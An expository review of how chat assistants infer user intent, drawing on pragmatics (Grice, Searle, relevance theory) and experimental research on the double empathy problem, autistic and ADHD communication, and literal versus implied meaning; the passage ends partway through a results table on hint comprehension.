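# How language models infer the intent of autistic and ADHD users, and the double empathy problem

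## Intent, implied meaning and neurotype

Language models are programs that continue text, and developers train some of them further to make chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. To answer well, an assistant has to infer what users want, because they seldom spell it out in full. Autistic people and people with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) often word things differently from the majority, so an assistant fitted to the majority's habits might misread what they want. Researchers have studied this kind of misunderstanding between people for more than a decade, but have studied it far less between people and models.

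Suppose a user asks an assistant to tidy up a report, and the assistant cuts a paragraph. The user writes, "Why did you delete that paragraph?" The user may want to know the reason before deciding anything, or may be annoyed and want the paragraph back. If the assistant only explains the cut, it will irritate the annoyed user. If it apologizes and restores the paragraph, the curious user won't learn the reason and may lose an edit they liked.

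The wording alone does not show whether the user is asking for information or complaining. In *Soliciting accounts with why-interrogatives in conversation*, Bolden and Robinson (2011) argue that questions like "Why did you do that?" show that the asker lacks knowledge the other person may be able to supply. They argue that these questions also convey that the act conflicts with common sense, which is why they often appear in complaints, criticism and blame. The user's message could therefore plausibly be a complaint. But Bolden and Robinson analysed talk between people, and people may ask software "why" questions with a different intent.

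### What is said and what is meant

Pragmatics is the study of how listeners get from the words to the speaker's meaning, and much of it goes back to lectures that the philosopher Paul Grice gave at Harvard in 1967. In *Logic and Conversation*, Grice (1975) imagined two people talking about a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other replies that he is doing quite well, likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. By mentioning prison, the second speaker might mean that the friend gives in easily to temptation, or that his colleagues are treacherous, without saying either. Grice called something a speaker means without saying it an "implicature".

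In his account, the listener works out the implied meaning by first presuming that people who talk to each other are cooperating. He spelled out this Cooperative Principle in a set of maxims, which say that speakers should give as much information as the exchange needs and no more, say only what they believe and have evidence for, be relevant, and be clear. When a remark seems to break a maxim, the listener looks for a further thought that would make the speaker cooperative, and assumes the speaker meant it. The remark about prison is irrelevant unless it hints at something, so the listener looks for the hint.

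This reasoning can go wrong. Grice noted that a speaker who gives more detail than the exchange needs can mislead a listener, who assumes the extra detail must have some point. A user who explains at length why they want a spreadsheet sorted may have no further point.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives a more everyday example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb answers that she has to work, meaning that she isn't going. To infer this, Alan has to consider his own question, assume that Barb is answering it, and use background knowledge, such as that going to the party is not work. If he had asked what she was doing that day, the same words would have meant something else. Barb can also cancel the implicature by adding that she might be able to leave early. The user with the missing paragraph could likewise add "I'm only curious". But people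 add such a phrase when they expect to be misread, and someone who hears no reproach in their own question has no reason to expect that.

Strictly speaking, Grice's definition covers only cases in which the speaker says that something is so, which leaves out a question that serves as a complaint. Such a question is better called an "indirect speech act", an utterance with the form of one act and the purpose of another. John Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1979) describes speakers who mean what the sentence says and also something more. For example, a speaker can use "I want you to do it" as a statement but primarily as a request. *Children with Autism Understand Indirect Speech Acts* contrasts "Can you close the window?", a request, with "Can you run for 1 hour?", which in most contexts is a real question about ability. The two sentences have the same grammatical form, so listeners have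 to tell them apart using what they know about windows, running and people.

Wilson and Sperber (2004), in *Relevance Theory*, kept Grice's idea that listeners infer what speakers intend, but dropped his maxims. In their account, the listener decodes the words, fills them out with assumptions from the context, tries possible meanings in the order they come to mind, and stops at the first one that makes the remark worth the effort of processing it. In the example of the deleted paragraph, a listener whose first assumption is that people ask "why" when they object will reach the complaint first and stop there. A listener who has just seen the same user ask why several other edits were made will reach the request for a reason first. Both have followed the procedure correctly, though Wilson and Sperber grant that the meaning a listener settles on "may well be false". They hold that it is still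 the best a rational listener can do.

The shortcut works because speakers who want to be understood choose words whose intended meaning will be the first to satisfy the listener. To do this, they must predict what the listener will find obvious. In relevance theory, an assumption is "mutually manifest" when it is available to two people and both can tell that they share it. Williams, Wharton and Jagoe argue in *Mutual (Mis)understanding* (2021) that understanding breaks down when either person wrongly takes an assumption to be mutually manifest, and that differences in perception and attention make this mistake more likely between autistic and non-autistic people. This would help explain the double empathy problem, Damian Milton's thesis that autistic and non-autistic people misunderstand each other, so the failure is not the autistic person's alone. The explanation is plausible but not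 firmly demonstrated. When eight autistic adults held short conversations with autistic and non-autistic partners for the study, mutual understanding was unexpectedly high in every kind of pairing.

de Marchena, Cuneo and colleagues (2025), in *Communication in Autistic Adults*, give an example that comes close to the deleted paragraph. Among autistic people, they write, it is often polite to ask questions in order to confirm that both sides have understood, and non-autistic people often take the same questions as rude or as a challenge to authority. They offer this as an illustration, without a figure for how often it happens.

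Whether there is a right way to hear such a question depends partly on where the habits of conversation come from. Grice accepted that people learn them in childhood, but he hoped to show, though he was not certain, that anyone who cares about the aims of conversation has reason to follow them. Other philosophers, whose work is described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argue that implicatures can be customs, just as women customarily wear saris in India but not in Mongolia. A custom serves a social purpose that a different custom could also have served. If "why did you" carries reproach by custom, then using the phrase without reproach is not a mistake in reasoning, and the speaker may simply not share the custom.

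### Autism, ADHD and neurotype

Autism and ADHD are both neurodevelopmental conditions. The World Health Organization's fact sheet *Autism* (2025) describes autism as a diverse group of conditions that involve some degree of difficulty with social interaction and communication. Other characteristics include a focus on details, difficulty moving from one activity to another and unusual reactions to sensations. ADHD begins in childhood, can last into adulthood, and involves inattention, or hyperactivity and impulsiveness, or both.

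Estimates of how many people are autistic depend heavily on how thoroughly people look for autism. WHO estimates that about 1 in 127 people worldwide were autistic in 2021, an average across studies with widely varying results. In the United States, *Prevalence and Early Identification of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children* (Shaw, Williams and colleagues) reports a prevalence of 1 in 31 among 8-year-olds in 2022, ranging from 9.7 per 1,000 in Laredo, Texas, to 53.1 per 1,000 at the California site. Recorded prevalence has climbed steeply since 1970, but *Rising Prevalence of Autism Linked to Detection, Not True Epidemic* (Psychiatric News, 2026) summarises a study in which cumulative incidence stayed stable across 12 consecutive birth cohorts, which suggests that the rise reflects better detection.

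*Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder Diagnosis, Treatment, and Telehealth Use in Adults* (2024) estimates from a survey that 15.5 million US adults, or 6.0%, had a current ADHD diagnosis in late 2023. About half of them were diagnosed at 18 or later. Autism also often goes undiagnosed until long after early childhood, according to WHO. A fair number of autistic and ADHD users therefore do not know that they are autistic or have ADHD, and could not tell an assistant.

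Autistic people often also have ADHD, according to the WHO, which gives no rate. Older statistics are little help because the standard American diagnostic manual did not allow clinicians to diagnose both conditions in the same person until 2013. The overlap also complicates research, since a study that compares autistic and non-autistic people without asking about ADHD may include people with ADHD in both groups.

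"Neurotype" means a broad style of cognition, such as autistic, ADHD or neurotypical. A neurotypical person has no neurodevelopmental condition, such as autism or ADHD. If a study excluded only autistic people from its comparison group, "non-autistic" is the accurate word for that group.

The label "autistic" covers very different people. Of the autistic 8-year-olds for whom Shaw and colleagues had information on cognitive ability, 39.6% had an intellectual disability. The Transmitter's *Prevalence of profound autism declines with new definition* (2026) reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention now estimates that nearly 17% of autistic 8-year-olds have profound autism, down from 27%. Part of the drop comes from a more precise definition, which covers children whose everyday functioning is far below their age and who either have an IQ below 50 or speak little or not at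 all. In long-term studies that de Marchena and colleagues cite, between 35% and 46% of adults diagnosed with autism in childhood spoke minimally or not at all. WHO notes that other autistic people have superior intellectual ability.

Most autism research leaves out people with significant cognitive disability, which de Marchena and colleagues call a major limitation of the field. Findings about "autistic communication" therefore mostly describe fluent speakers. The people left out are presumably also rare among those who type long messages to chatbots. Even among fluent speakers, a group average is weak evidence of what any one person meant by a blunt question.

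Some people prefer "autistic person", which treats autism as part of who someone is, and others prefer "person with autism", which puts the person first. WHO's fact sheet uses both. The text below uses "autistic people", as most of the writing on double empathy does, and "people with ADHD" or, for short, "ADHD users".

### Where a model's reading comes from

A model's "reading" of a message is shorthand for what the user would have to want for the model's answer to fit. If a user asks why the model removed a paragraph, an explanation fits a request for the reason, while an apology with the paragraph restored fits a complaint. Training and the conversation together determine which answer the model gives.

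In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous amount of writing. If people in that writing mostly answer "Why did you delete that?" with an apology, the model learns that an apology is a likely continuation. Most people don't have autism or ADHD, so most of the writers probably didn't either, though nobody has counted, and on some online forums most writers surely do.

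Developers then apply preference training, which adjusts the model towards answers preferred by raters, who may be people or other models. Typically a rater compares two answers to the same message and picks the better one. A rater who sees only the question about the paragraph has to guess what the user meant, usually with no way of asking. If most raters guess that it is a complaint, training pushes the model towards treating such questions as complaints, and the minority's guesses have little effect.

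Developers also write guidelines for how their models should behave, and several publish them. In these documents, developers commonly ask models to consider what a user wants as well as the literal request. Developers may use the guidelines to instruct raters or produce training examples, so much of the guidelines' effect comes through training.

The rest comes from the text the model is given, which includes standing instructions from the company that runs the service, earlier messages and sometimes stored notes about the user. If the user has asked about several edits and replied "thanks, makes sense" each time, this context favours reading the next question as a request for a reason, while a run of curt corrections favours reading it as a complaint. A first message comes with hardly any of this context, so the model relies mostly on defaults from training. In relevance theory's terms,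 those defaults are the most accessible assumptions.

One question is whether models misread autistic people and people with ADHD more often than other users, where misreading means assigning a user a goal or attitude that the user did not have. Another is whose norms the "typical" reading reflects when a model chooses it. A model could make no more mistakes with autistic users than with anyone else and still hold everyone to one group's norms, if autistic users had learned to reword their questions before sending them.

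## The double empathy problem and the studies that test it

For decades, psychologists usually explained misunderstandings between autistic and non-autistic people by saying that autistic people lack a "theory of mind". Durham University's *Autistic people are not mind blind* (2026) describes this as the ability to recognise that other people's thoughts, beliefs and emotions may differ from one's own. This ability lets someone understand, for example, that a friend can be mistaken without lying.

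The explanation goes back to an experiment that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985. A doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, a second doll moves the marble to a box, and the child has to say where the first doll will look for it. Most of the autistic children chose the box, where the marble actually was. The Durham article goes too far when it rejects the whole theory as wrong and calls the evidence for it weak and inconsistent. *Do you feel me?* (Cheang, Skjevling and colleagues, 2024) cites a systematic review in which autistic people did much worse than non-autistic people on theory-of-mind tasks, though it adds that critics have found numerous flaws in the underlying studies.

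### Milton's thesis and its four claims

Damian Milton, an autistic sociologist, objected that the theory covers only one of the two people in a conversation. In *On the ontological status of autism*, Milton (2012) defined the double empathy problem as "a disjuncture in reciprocity between two differently disposed social actors", which widens as their ways of perceiving the world diverge. Two people with very different outlooks will each tend to misunderstand what the other means.

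Milton's argument starts from the idea that people construct the subtext of a conversation between them as they talk, rather than following a fixed set of rules that one person knows and the other has failed to learn. What neurotypical people call empathy is their habit of assuming they understand other people's thoughts and motives. When they apply it to an autistic person, Milton wrote, it is "often wildly inaccurate", and the autistic person often finds it invasive, especially if the other person ignores their protests. Both people experience the failure, so he placed it in the interaction and not in either of them.

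He did not think autistic and non-autistic people experience such a breakdown equally. It is unusual for the non-autistic person but part of everyday life for the autistic person. The person whose behaviour counts as normal can also easily put the trouble down to the other person's condition. This restores their own sense that all is well, but does nothing for the other person.

Milton accepted that autistic people often lack insight into how neurotypical people see things, and argued that the reverse is equally true. His paper is five pages long and contains no data. According to Cheang and colleagues, he based the idea on his own experience, anecdotal accounts and limited qualitative research. He credited the autistic writer Jim Sinclair and the philosopher Ian Hacking with earlier remarks that the problem is mutual.

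The thesis contains at least four claims, which need different kinds of evidence:

- Non-autistic people misread autistic people.
- Autistic people understand each other better than they understand non-autistic people. Milton implied this without spelling it out.
- Mismatch between the two people causes the breakdown, and autism in itself does not.
- Autistic people do most of the adapting, because they have to get by in a neurotypical world, while few neurotypical people need to understand an autistic person.

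To test the mismatch claim, an experiment needs both autistic and non-autistic observers, and each group must try to read both autistic and non-autistic people. If autistic people have trouble reading others, the autistic observers will do worse with everyone. If autistic people are hard to read, both groups of observers will do worse with autistic people. Only the mismatch account predicts that each group will do best with its own members. Several of the best-known experiments have only non-autistic observers, so they cannot show whether autistic people are hard for everyone to read or only for non-autistic people.

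### Misreading by non-autistic people

Cheang and colleagues describe two experiments from 2016 in which observers had very little information. Sheppard and colleagues showed non-autistic viewers short silent clips of people reacting to one of four situations, such as a joke or a compliment. The viewers found it harder to identify the situation when the person reacting was autistic, even though they judged autistic people to be as expressive as non-autistic people in three of the four situations. Edey and colleagues asked autistic and non-autistic people to animate triangles to show them coaxing, mocking, seducing or surprising each other. Non-autistic viewers were better at interpreting animations made by non-autistic people, while autistic viewers interpreted both groups' animations equally well.

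A study of photographed faces, also described by Cheang and colleagues, fits Milton's theory less well. Non-autistic observers were worse at recognising autistic people's expressions than non-autistic people's, but autistic observers were just as poor at recognising the autistic expressions. This suggests that those expressions were hard for anyone to read.

In Cheang and colleagues' own experiment, 81 adults from the general population watched clips of people recounting emotional events from their lives and continuously rated how strongly the narrator was feeling. The researchers correlated these ratings with the narrator's own. Viewers tracked the strength of autistic narrators' feelings a little less closely in sad and happy stories. The average correlation for sad stories was 0.91 with non-autistic narrators and 0.86 with autistic ones, and for happy stories it was 0.87 and 0.78. The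 correlations did not differ significantly between the groups for anger, fear or neutral stories. Viewers could mostly name the emotion, and did so equally well for both groups.

Only two of the narrators were autistic, so the difference may have come from those two people. A preprint with more narrators, *Nuances of Double Empathy in Autistic and Non-Autistic People*, makes this more likely. In that study, 141 autistic and 94 non-autistic adults rated the emotions of narrators from a pool of five autistic and five non-autistic people. Overall, raters were no less accurate with the autistic narrators.

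All of these experiments measured how well people read others' emotions or mental states. The misreadings that matter for an assistant are about a user's goal or attitude, and some research on people comes closer to that. *Neurotype-Matching, but Not Being Autistic, Influences Self and Observer Ratings* (Crompton, Sharp and colleagues, 2020) cites a finding that non-autistic people overestimate how egocentric their autistic relatives are. *Non-autistic observers both detect and demonstrate the double empathy problem* (Jones, Botha and colleagues, 2023) cites studies in which non-autistic people wrongly saw autistic people as deceptive in criminal justice settings and as misbehaving at work.

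### First impressions with and without a voice

A person can also form a bad impression of someone without misreading any particular thought or motive. Sasson, Faso and colleagues (2017), in *Neurotypical Peers are Less Willing to Interact with Those with Autism*, tested which parts of a person's behaviour produce such impressions. They filmed 20 autistic and 20 non-autistic adults doing a mock audition for a television show, and turned about ten seconds of each film into a video with sound, a silent video, a sound recording, a still image and a written transcript. Each of 214 students judged all 40 people in one of these formats, without knowing that the study concerned autism.

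Raters scored traits such as awkwardness and likeability, and said how willing they would be to talk to the person, sit next to them or live nearby. On a scale from 0 to 3, autistic people averaged 1.46 and non-autistic people 1.76. The gap was by far the largest for awkwardness, and there was no significant gap in trustworthiness or intelligence. The autistic group was rated less favorably in every format that included a face or a voice, even the still image. In the transcripts the gap was small and not statistically significant. Sasson and colleagues concluded that the negative impressions came from the autistic people's style rather than from what they said.

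An assistant that receives only text cannot see a user's face or hear their voice. If an autistic person's face and voice are what put people off, typing removes the main source of the bias, and an autistic user might get a fairer reception from a chatbot than from a stranger in a room.

The transcript result gives only weak support to that hope. The gap was about 0.3 standard deviations, and with 20 speakers in each group the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Later evidence also conflicts with it. *Seeing it in others versus doing it yourself*, a paper on children's conversation, cites a study in which non-autistic children aged six to nine were less keen to befriend autistic children even when judging only from transcribed speech.

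A transcript of someone introducing themselves is also a poor substitute for a typed request. Nobody in the audition was asking for anything, so the raters had no request to misunderstand. The meaning of a user's message often depends on a single phrase such as "why did you", and without a tone of voice it is harder to tell whether the phrase is a reproach. Removing the voice may take away information as well as a source of prejudice.

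### Passing a story down a chain

To measure whether people understand each other, researchers need a task with a right answer. One such task is the diffusion chain, a controlled version of the game Telephone, or Chinese whispers. A researcher tells a story to the first person, who retells it to a second, who retells it to a third, and so on. The researchers count how many details remain at each step. To test double empathy, they compare chains of autistic people, chains of non-autistic people, and mixed chains in which the two alternate.

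In *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective* (2020), Crompton, Ropar and colleagues had 72 adults pass information along chains of eight. Autistic chains kept about as many details as non-autistic chains, while mixed chains lost details faster and had lower rapport. The mismatch account predicts this pattern, and the study became the most direct experimental evidence for the thesis.

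The study's 72 participants were divided into nine chains of eight, with three chains of each type. Once someone drops a detail, it is unlikely to come back, so one forgetful person can lower the scores of everyone after them in the chain. This makes the sample effectively smaller than 72, but the original analysis was a standard regression on individual scores, which doesn't account for this.

Crompton, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people*, repeated the experiment on a larger scale. The journal accepted their plan before they collected the data (a registered report), so they could not choose the analysis to suit the result. They tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in 54 chains of up to six people. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, and the analysis allowed for differences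 between chains. Two thirds of the places were in chains whose members knew one another's diagnostic status, as in 2020. Members of the other chains did not.

Autistic chains again did about as well as non-autistic ones, but this time so did the mixed chains. The researchers compared a model that included chain type with a simpler one that ignored it, using Bayes factors, which measure how much better one model predicts the data than another. The Bayes factors were 7.91 to 1 in favour of the simpler model for the fictional story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage, conventionally considered moderate and extremely strong evidence respectively.

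On the fictional story, however, autistic chains lost details slightly faster than non-autistic chains, which nobody had predicted. This result should probably carry little weight, because it only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.042), it did not appear with the factual passage, and the Bayes factor of 7.91 counts against models that include it. Taken at face value, it would favour the older view that autistic people communicate less well in general.

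Crompton and colleagues suggest several reasons why the breakdown in mixed chains did not reappear. Their new participants were more varied in age, gender, ethnicity and route to diagnosis, which may have obscured the effect of neurotype. If so, neurotype presumably matters less in this task than the 2020 result suggested, because people also differ in these ways outside the laboratory. The new participants were also younger, and younger autistic people may do more masking (hiding autistic traits to pass as neurotypical). Nobody measured masking, so this is a guess. They also point out that retelling a passage is more one-way than conversation. This seems the most serious limitation, since the listener only has to remember what the speaker said and rarely has to work out why they said it.

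Wilks, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Visuospatial information transfer and task self-assessment*, used the same method with a puzzle. The first person watched a video of someone twisting a toy of 24 connected wedges into the shape of a dog, then showed the next person how to do it. All three chain types did about equally well. This extends the null result to another task, but the participants are almost certainly the same people as in the replication, so it is not an independent confirmation. Both papers report 154 autistic participants with a mean age of 28.68, of whom 51.3% were women, tested at the same three sites in the same period.

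*Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism* (De Laet, Nijhof and Wiersema, 2026) summarises two further experiments that used more interactive tasks. In one, Geelhand and colleagues (2024) gave pairs a collaborative referencing task, in which partners have to agree on which item one of them is describing. Non-autistic pairs were faster than both autistic and mixed pairs. Autistic pairs were no more efficient than mixed pairs, though they should have been if a shared neurotype made the difference.

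Jameson and Bean (2025) studied whether partners' language became more alike as they talked. In grammar, autistic pairs converged more than non-autistic pairs overall, but not more than mixed pairs. In meaning, mixed pairs drifted further apart than either kind of matched pair. The last result fits the mismatch account, but Jameson and Bean judged that their findings as a whole did not consistently support it.

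### Guessing what someone was thinking

De Laet and colleagues at Ghent University ran the experiment closest to inferring intent. They secretly filmed five pairs of strangers, each with one autistic and one non-autistic person. The pairs chatted to get to know each other, then worked out the rules of a game. Afterwards, each person watched the film and wrote down what they had been thinking. This let the researchers compare a viewer's guess about what a person was thinking with what that person had reported, whereas many such tests rely on an answer the researchers consider correct.

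The viewers were 55 autistic and 51 non-autistic adults who did not know which people in the films were autistic. They guessed at 38 thoughts, and four raters scored each guess from 0 for no overlap with the real thought to 2 for a close match. The mismatch account predicts that viewers would be most accurate with people of their own neurotype. De Laet and colleagues found no such pattern. The non-autistic viewers were more accurate overall, whether they were watching autistic or non-autistic people.

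This is evidence for something like the older theory, because the autistic viewers were still at a disadvantage when they watched other autistic people. It is also evidence against the claim that non-autistic people misread autistic people, since neither group of viewers guessed autistic people's thoughts significantly less accurately than non-autistic people's, though both found them harder to guess.

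All viewers guessed people's thoughts better during the game, where the situation narrows down what a person is likely to be thinking. But the improvement was much larger for non-autistic people's thoughts than for autistic people's. De Laet and colleagues suggest that autistic people's thoughts may be less closely tied to the situation and therefore less predictable.

The study's design may have hidden an advantage autistic people have in understanding each other. Every autistic person in the films was talking to a non-autistic partner and may have been masking, so the viewers never saw two autistic people at ease with each other. The researchers also left out the thoughts that a separate group had rated least likely in context, which may have included some that an outsider would most easily get wrong. The viewers could not ask the person questions, as they could in a real conversation.

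*Nuances of Double Empathy* found a faint sign of the predicted pattern. Autistic raters were more accurate than non-autistic raters at following how positive or negative an autistic storyteller felt, but the difference was very small (0.13 standard deviations) and not statistically significant (p = 0.059). Unlike the Ghent study, it found no overall difference in accuracy between the two groups. The studies may disagree because raters in this one tracked feelings instead of guessing thoughts.

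### Feeling at ease with each other

Findings on rapport, the sense that an interaction is going well, support the thesis better than findings on accuracy do. Crompton and colleagues asked the 72 adults in the 2020 chain experiment to rate how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward their interactions had been, with a maximum total of 500. People paired with someone of their own neurotype averaged 407, and people in mixed pairs averaged 351. Non-autistic pairs gave the highest ratings, followed by autistic pairs and then mixed pairs. If autism by itself damaged rapport, autistic pairs should have given the lowest ratings.

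The participants knew their partners' diagnostic status, so their expectations may have affected the ratings. In a second study, Crompton and colleagues therefore showed videos of nine of these pairs to autistic and non-autistic observers who did not know who was autistic. Both groups of observers rated autistic pairs highest, non-autistic pairs next and mixed pairs lowest. But the people in the videos knew their partners' status, which may have changed how they behaved. *Investigating Markers of Rapport in Autistic and Nonautistic Interactions* analyses the same sample again, so several papers that might seem to offer separate support rest on one group of 72 people.

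The result is weaker in other samples. Jones and colleagues had 102 non-autistic students watch five-minute conversations between men meeting for the first time. On a scale from 1 to 8, the students rated the smoothness of the conversations at 5.13 for non-autistic pairs, 4.72 for autistic pairs and 4.60 for mixed pairs. Mixed pairs scored significantly lower than non-autistic pairs, but not significantly lower than autistic pairs. In their summary for lay readers, Jones and colleagues nevertheless write that observers rated mixed conversations the least successful. It would be just as fair to conclude from these figures that observers preferred conversations with no autistic person in them.

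*Rapport in same and mixed neurotype groups of autistic and non-autistic adults* (Foster, Ackerman and colleagues, 2025) studied groups instead of pairs. The researchers had 143 adults build towers of wooden blocks in 36 groups, nearly all of four people. Overall rapport did not differ significantly between types of group. All-autistic groups found the task more enjoyable and friendly than mixed groups did, but the researchers did not correct for testing several ratings separately.

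Autistic people's estimated rapport fell from about 415 out of 500 when everyone else in the group was autistic to about 339 when nobody else was. Non-autistic people's rapport stayed at around 415 to 424 whoever they were with. This difference between autistic and non-autistic people was statistically significant for ease and enjoyment, but not for overall rapport. Foster and colleagues had expected non-autistic people to feel uncomfortable in the minority too, because the double empathy problem is supposed to affect both sides, but the non-autistic participants did not.

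In the 2025 replication, people in non-autistic chains reported the highest rapport, while autistic and mixed chains hardly differed from each other. Crompton and colleagues also compared chains whose members knew one another's diagnostic status with chains whose members did not. Listeners rated rapport about 20 points higher, out of 500, when they knew. Tellers rated it 18 points higher, but this difference just missed statistical significance. Knowing made no clear difference to how much of the story was retained.

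So people can feel more at ease without understanding each other any better. De Laet and colleagues note that in all the studies that clearly supported a same-neurotype advantage, participants knew who was autistic. They suggest that knowing they share an identity makes people feel that they belong, and that people may then assume they are understood. They also allow that this knowledge could improve actual understanding, because people would know whose perspective to adopt. There was little sign of this in the replication, but it tested memory for a story, not the reading of intentions.

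The ease people report is still real and important. Someone who doesn't have to mask may well have a better conversation, even if neither person remembers more of it. But reports of ease don't measure understanding, and the same is true with chatbots. A user can find an assistant pleasant to talk to even when it misunderstands their question.

### Who does the adapting

Milton's claim about adaptation follows partly from autistic people being a small minority. Most of the people an autistic person meets are not autistic, while a non-autistic person may go for days without knowingly talking to an autistic person. Autistic people therefore get constant practice at interacting with non-autistic people, and they also have far more to lose when an interaction fails.

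Two studies give some signs of the effort autistic people make with non-autistic partners. In Geelhand and colleagues' referencing task, autistic people used more words with a non-autistic partner than with an autistic one, which the researchers took as evidence that autistic people were adjusting to their partner. In Foster and colleagues' block-building groups, rapport depended on who else was in the group for autistic people but not for non-autistic people. The researchers think the effort of masking among several non-autistic people may be part of the reason, but they did not measure that effort.

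Milton also suggested that many autistic people have gained more insight into neurotypical society than neurotypical people have into autistic people. The Ghent experiment does not support this, since non-autistic viewers were more accurate than autistic viewers even when they watched autistic people. Guessing a stranger's thoughts from a video is a narrow test of insight into a society, however. Autistic people could also be doing most of the adapting without getting better at understanding non-autistic people. Someone can learn to make eye contact, or to add "just curious" to a question, without knowing why other people need it.

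### One theory or several

The experiments described so far measured memory for a story, the shape of a toy dog, guesses at thoughts, changes in emotional intensity, enjoyment, and willingness to live next door to someone. Researchers have presented all of these measures as relevant to double empathy. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah argue in a 2025 critique that this variety reflects a weakness in the theory itself. According to De Laet and colleagues' summary, they object that the theory lacks a formal structure with clear, testable predictions, and that researchers use its name for different social and cognitive processes.

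The way researchers interpret their results supports the complaint. Foster and colleagues predicted that both groups would lose rapport when they were in the minority, found a drop only among autistic people, and concluded that their findings "largely align" with the theory. Cheang and colleagues say their results support it, though they acknowledge testing only one side of a two-sided claim. When mixed chains did as well as the others, Crompton and colleagues suggested that the task might have missed the difficulties of real conversation. Each interpretation is reasonable on its own, but together they leave it unclear what result would count against the theory.

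A defender could answer that Milton never offered a formula for predicting scores. He wrote as a sociologist, and criticised psychologists for assuming that social life follows a definable set of norms against which they can measure people. On this view, his thesis is about where to place responsibility for a misunderstanding, and an experiment on story recall cannot refute it. This is a fair reading of the 2012 paper, but it also means that a successful replication would not have supported the thesis, and its supporters have often cited the 2020 result as evidence.

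The better course is to drop the single label and ask about each claim separately, because the evidence for them differs a good deal.

### How the claims stand

Non-autistic people misread some of the signals autistic people give, especially in silent clips and photographs. It is much less certain that they also misread what autistic people think or intend in ordinary conversation, and the most direct test found no significant difference. Strong evidence shows that they form worse impressions of autistic people, often within seconds.

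Autistic people often report that they understand each other better, but experiments have not shown that they do. The experiments do support the claim that many autistic people feel more comfortable together, at least when they know that the others are autistic.

Nobody has established that mismatch causes the breakdown. The strongest evidence for it came from an experiment with nine chains of people, and a larger experiment with 54 chains did not replicate the result. The idea that autistic people are simply poor communicators is also poorly supported, since autistic chains kept about as much information as non-autistic chains in both experiments. The Ghent result suggests that some autistic people have a general difficulty guessing what others are thinking, which could exist alongside mismatch.

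Autistic people very plausibly do most of the adapting, given how outnumbered they are, but hardly any of these experiments have measured it. It is also the claim that depends least on the others, because a minority may have to adjust to a majority's habits even if both sides are equally good at reading each other.

None of these experiments tests the double empathy problem for ADHD. Milton's definition is broad enough to cover any two people with sufficiently different outlooks, but his paper is about autism, and the later experiments grouped participants only by whether they were autistic. The 2025 replication screened its non-autistic participants for autistic traits, which would not necessarily exclude someone with ADHD. The Ghent team excluded non-autistic people with any psychiatric or neurological history but let autistic participants have other diagnoses, so some of the difference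 it found could be due to conditions other than autism. Any claim that ADHD users face a double empathy problem, with people or with models, is for now an extrapolation from autism research.

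## How autistic and ADHD people use and interpret language

An assistant has to interpret what its users write, but most research on autism and language tests how autistic people interpret what others say. *Pragmatic reasoning in autism* (Geurts, Kissine and van Tiel, 2019) notes this imbalance and also focuses on comprehension. Such experiments can at least show whether autistic people take words as literally as they are reputed to. If they don't, an assistant that took every autistic user's message strictly literally would misread those users.

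Autistic people have had a reputation for taking language literally for as long as autism has been a diagnosis. Leo Kanner, who wrote some of the first descriptions of autistic children in the 1940s, counted "literalness" among their core features. Geurts and colleagues quote a later example from the psychologist Francesca Happé, in which an adult asks a child to stick her coat down somewhere and the child asks for glue. Geurts and colleagues argue that two decades of experiments don't support such a general claim, because autistic people have trouble with some kinds of implied meaning and not with others.

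### "Some", requests and hints

A person who says "I did some of the homework" usually implies that they didn't do all of it. Linguists call this a scalar implicature, because "some" is weaker than "all" on a scale and the speaker could have chosen the stronger word. Pijnacker and colleagues (2009) asked 28 autistic and 28 non-autistic adults whether sentences such as "Some sparrows are birds" were true. That sentence is literally true, since all sparrows are birds, so anyone who answers "false" has taken "some" to mean "not all". The two groups answered "false" about equally often, and Chevallier and colleagues (2010) got the same result.

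Later findings are less clear-cut. *The Understanding of Scalar Implicatures in Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Schaeken, Van Haeren and Bambini, 2018) describes autistic children's responses to such sentences as "dichotomized", or more all-or-nothing. An experiment by Hochstein and colleagues (2018), described by Geurts and colleagues, used the sentence "Some of the boxes have strawberries". This implies "not all" only if the speaker has looked in every box. Non-autistic participants allowed for this, but autistic participants inferred "not all" either way. They read more into the sentence than the speaker meant, which is the opposite of being too literal.

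Requests phrased as questions are closer to what users type. Deliens, Papastamou and colleagues (2018), in *Selective Pragmatic Impairment in Autism Spectrum Disorder*, tested how 24 autistic and 24 neurotypical French speakers with similar IQs responded to them. Participants saw a grid of coloured shapes with "yes" and "no" buttons below it, and heard sentences such as "Can you move the red circle to the left of the yellow rectangle?" They could answer this as a question by pressing "yes", or treat it as a request and move the circle. Autistic participants moved the shape as often as neurotypical participants did. When the sentence began with "Is it possible to", which French speakers mostly use for real questions, neurotypical participants moved the shape less often, but autistic participants did not.

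When autistic participants did answer a "Can you" question with "yes", they took about four seconds longer than neurotypical participants who did the same. This suggests that the literal reading wasn't the first to occur to them. Ozonoff and Miller (1996) had found that autistic participants took "Can you" questions as requests even when the context favoured a literal question.

Hints are harder, because nothing in their wording marks them as requests. *Autistic and non-autistic adults use discourse context to determine a speaker's intention* (Frost, Nagano and Zane, 2024) presented hints in short written stories, so its experiment comes closest to a text chat. In one story, a friend in your car says they are cold. If the friend knows the heater is broken, this is only a comment, but otherwise it is probably a request to turn the heater on. In the experiment, 26 autistic and 26 neurotypical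 students each read eight stories and chose between a literal paraphrase of the remark and a request.

| What the speaker knew | Paraphrase that fits | Autistic students who chose it | Neurotypical students who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| That the request would be pointless | Literal comment or question | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Nothing of the obstacle | Request | 86.5% | 82.7% |

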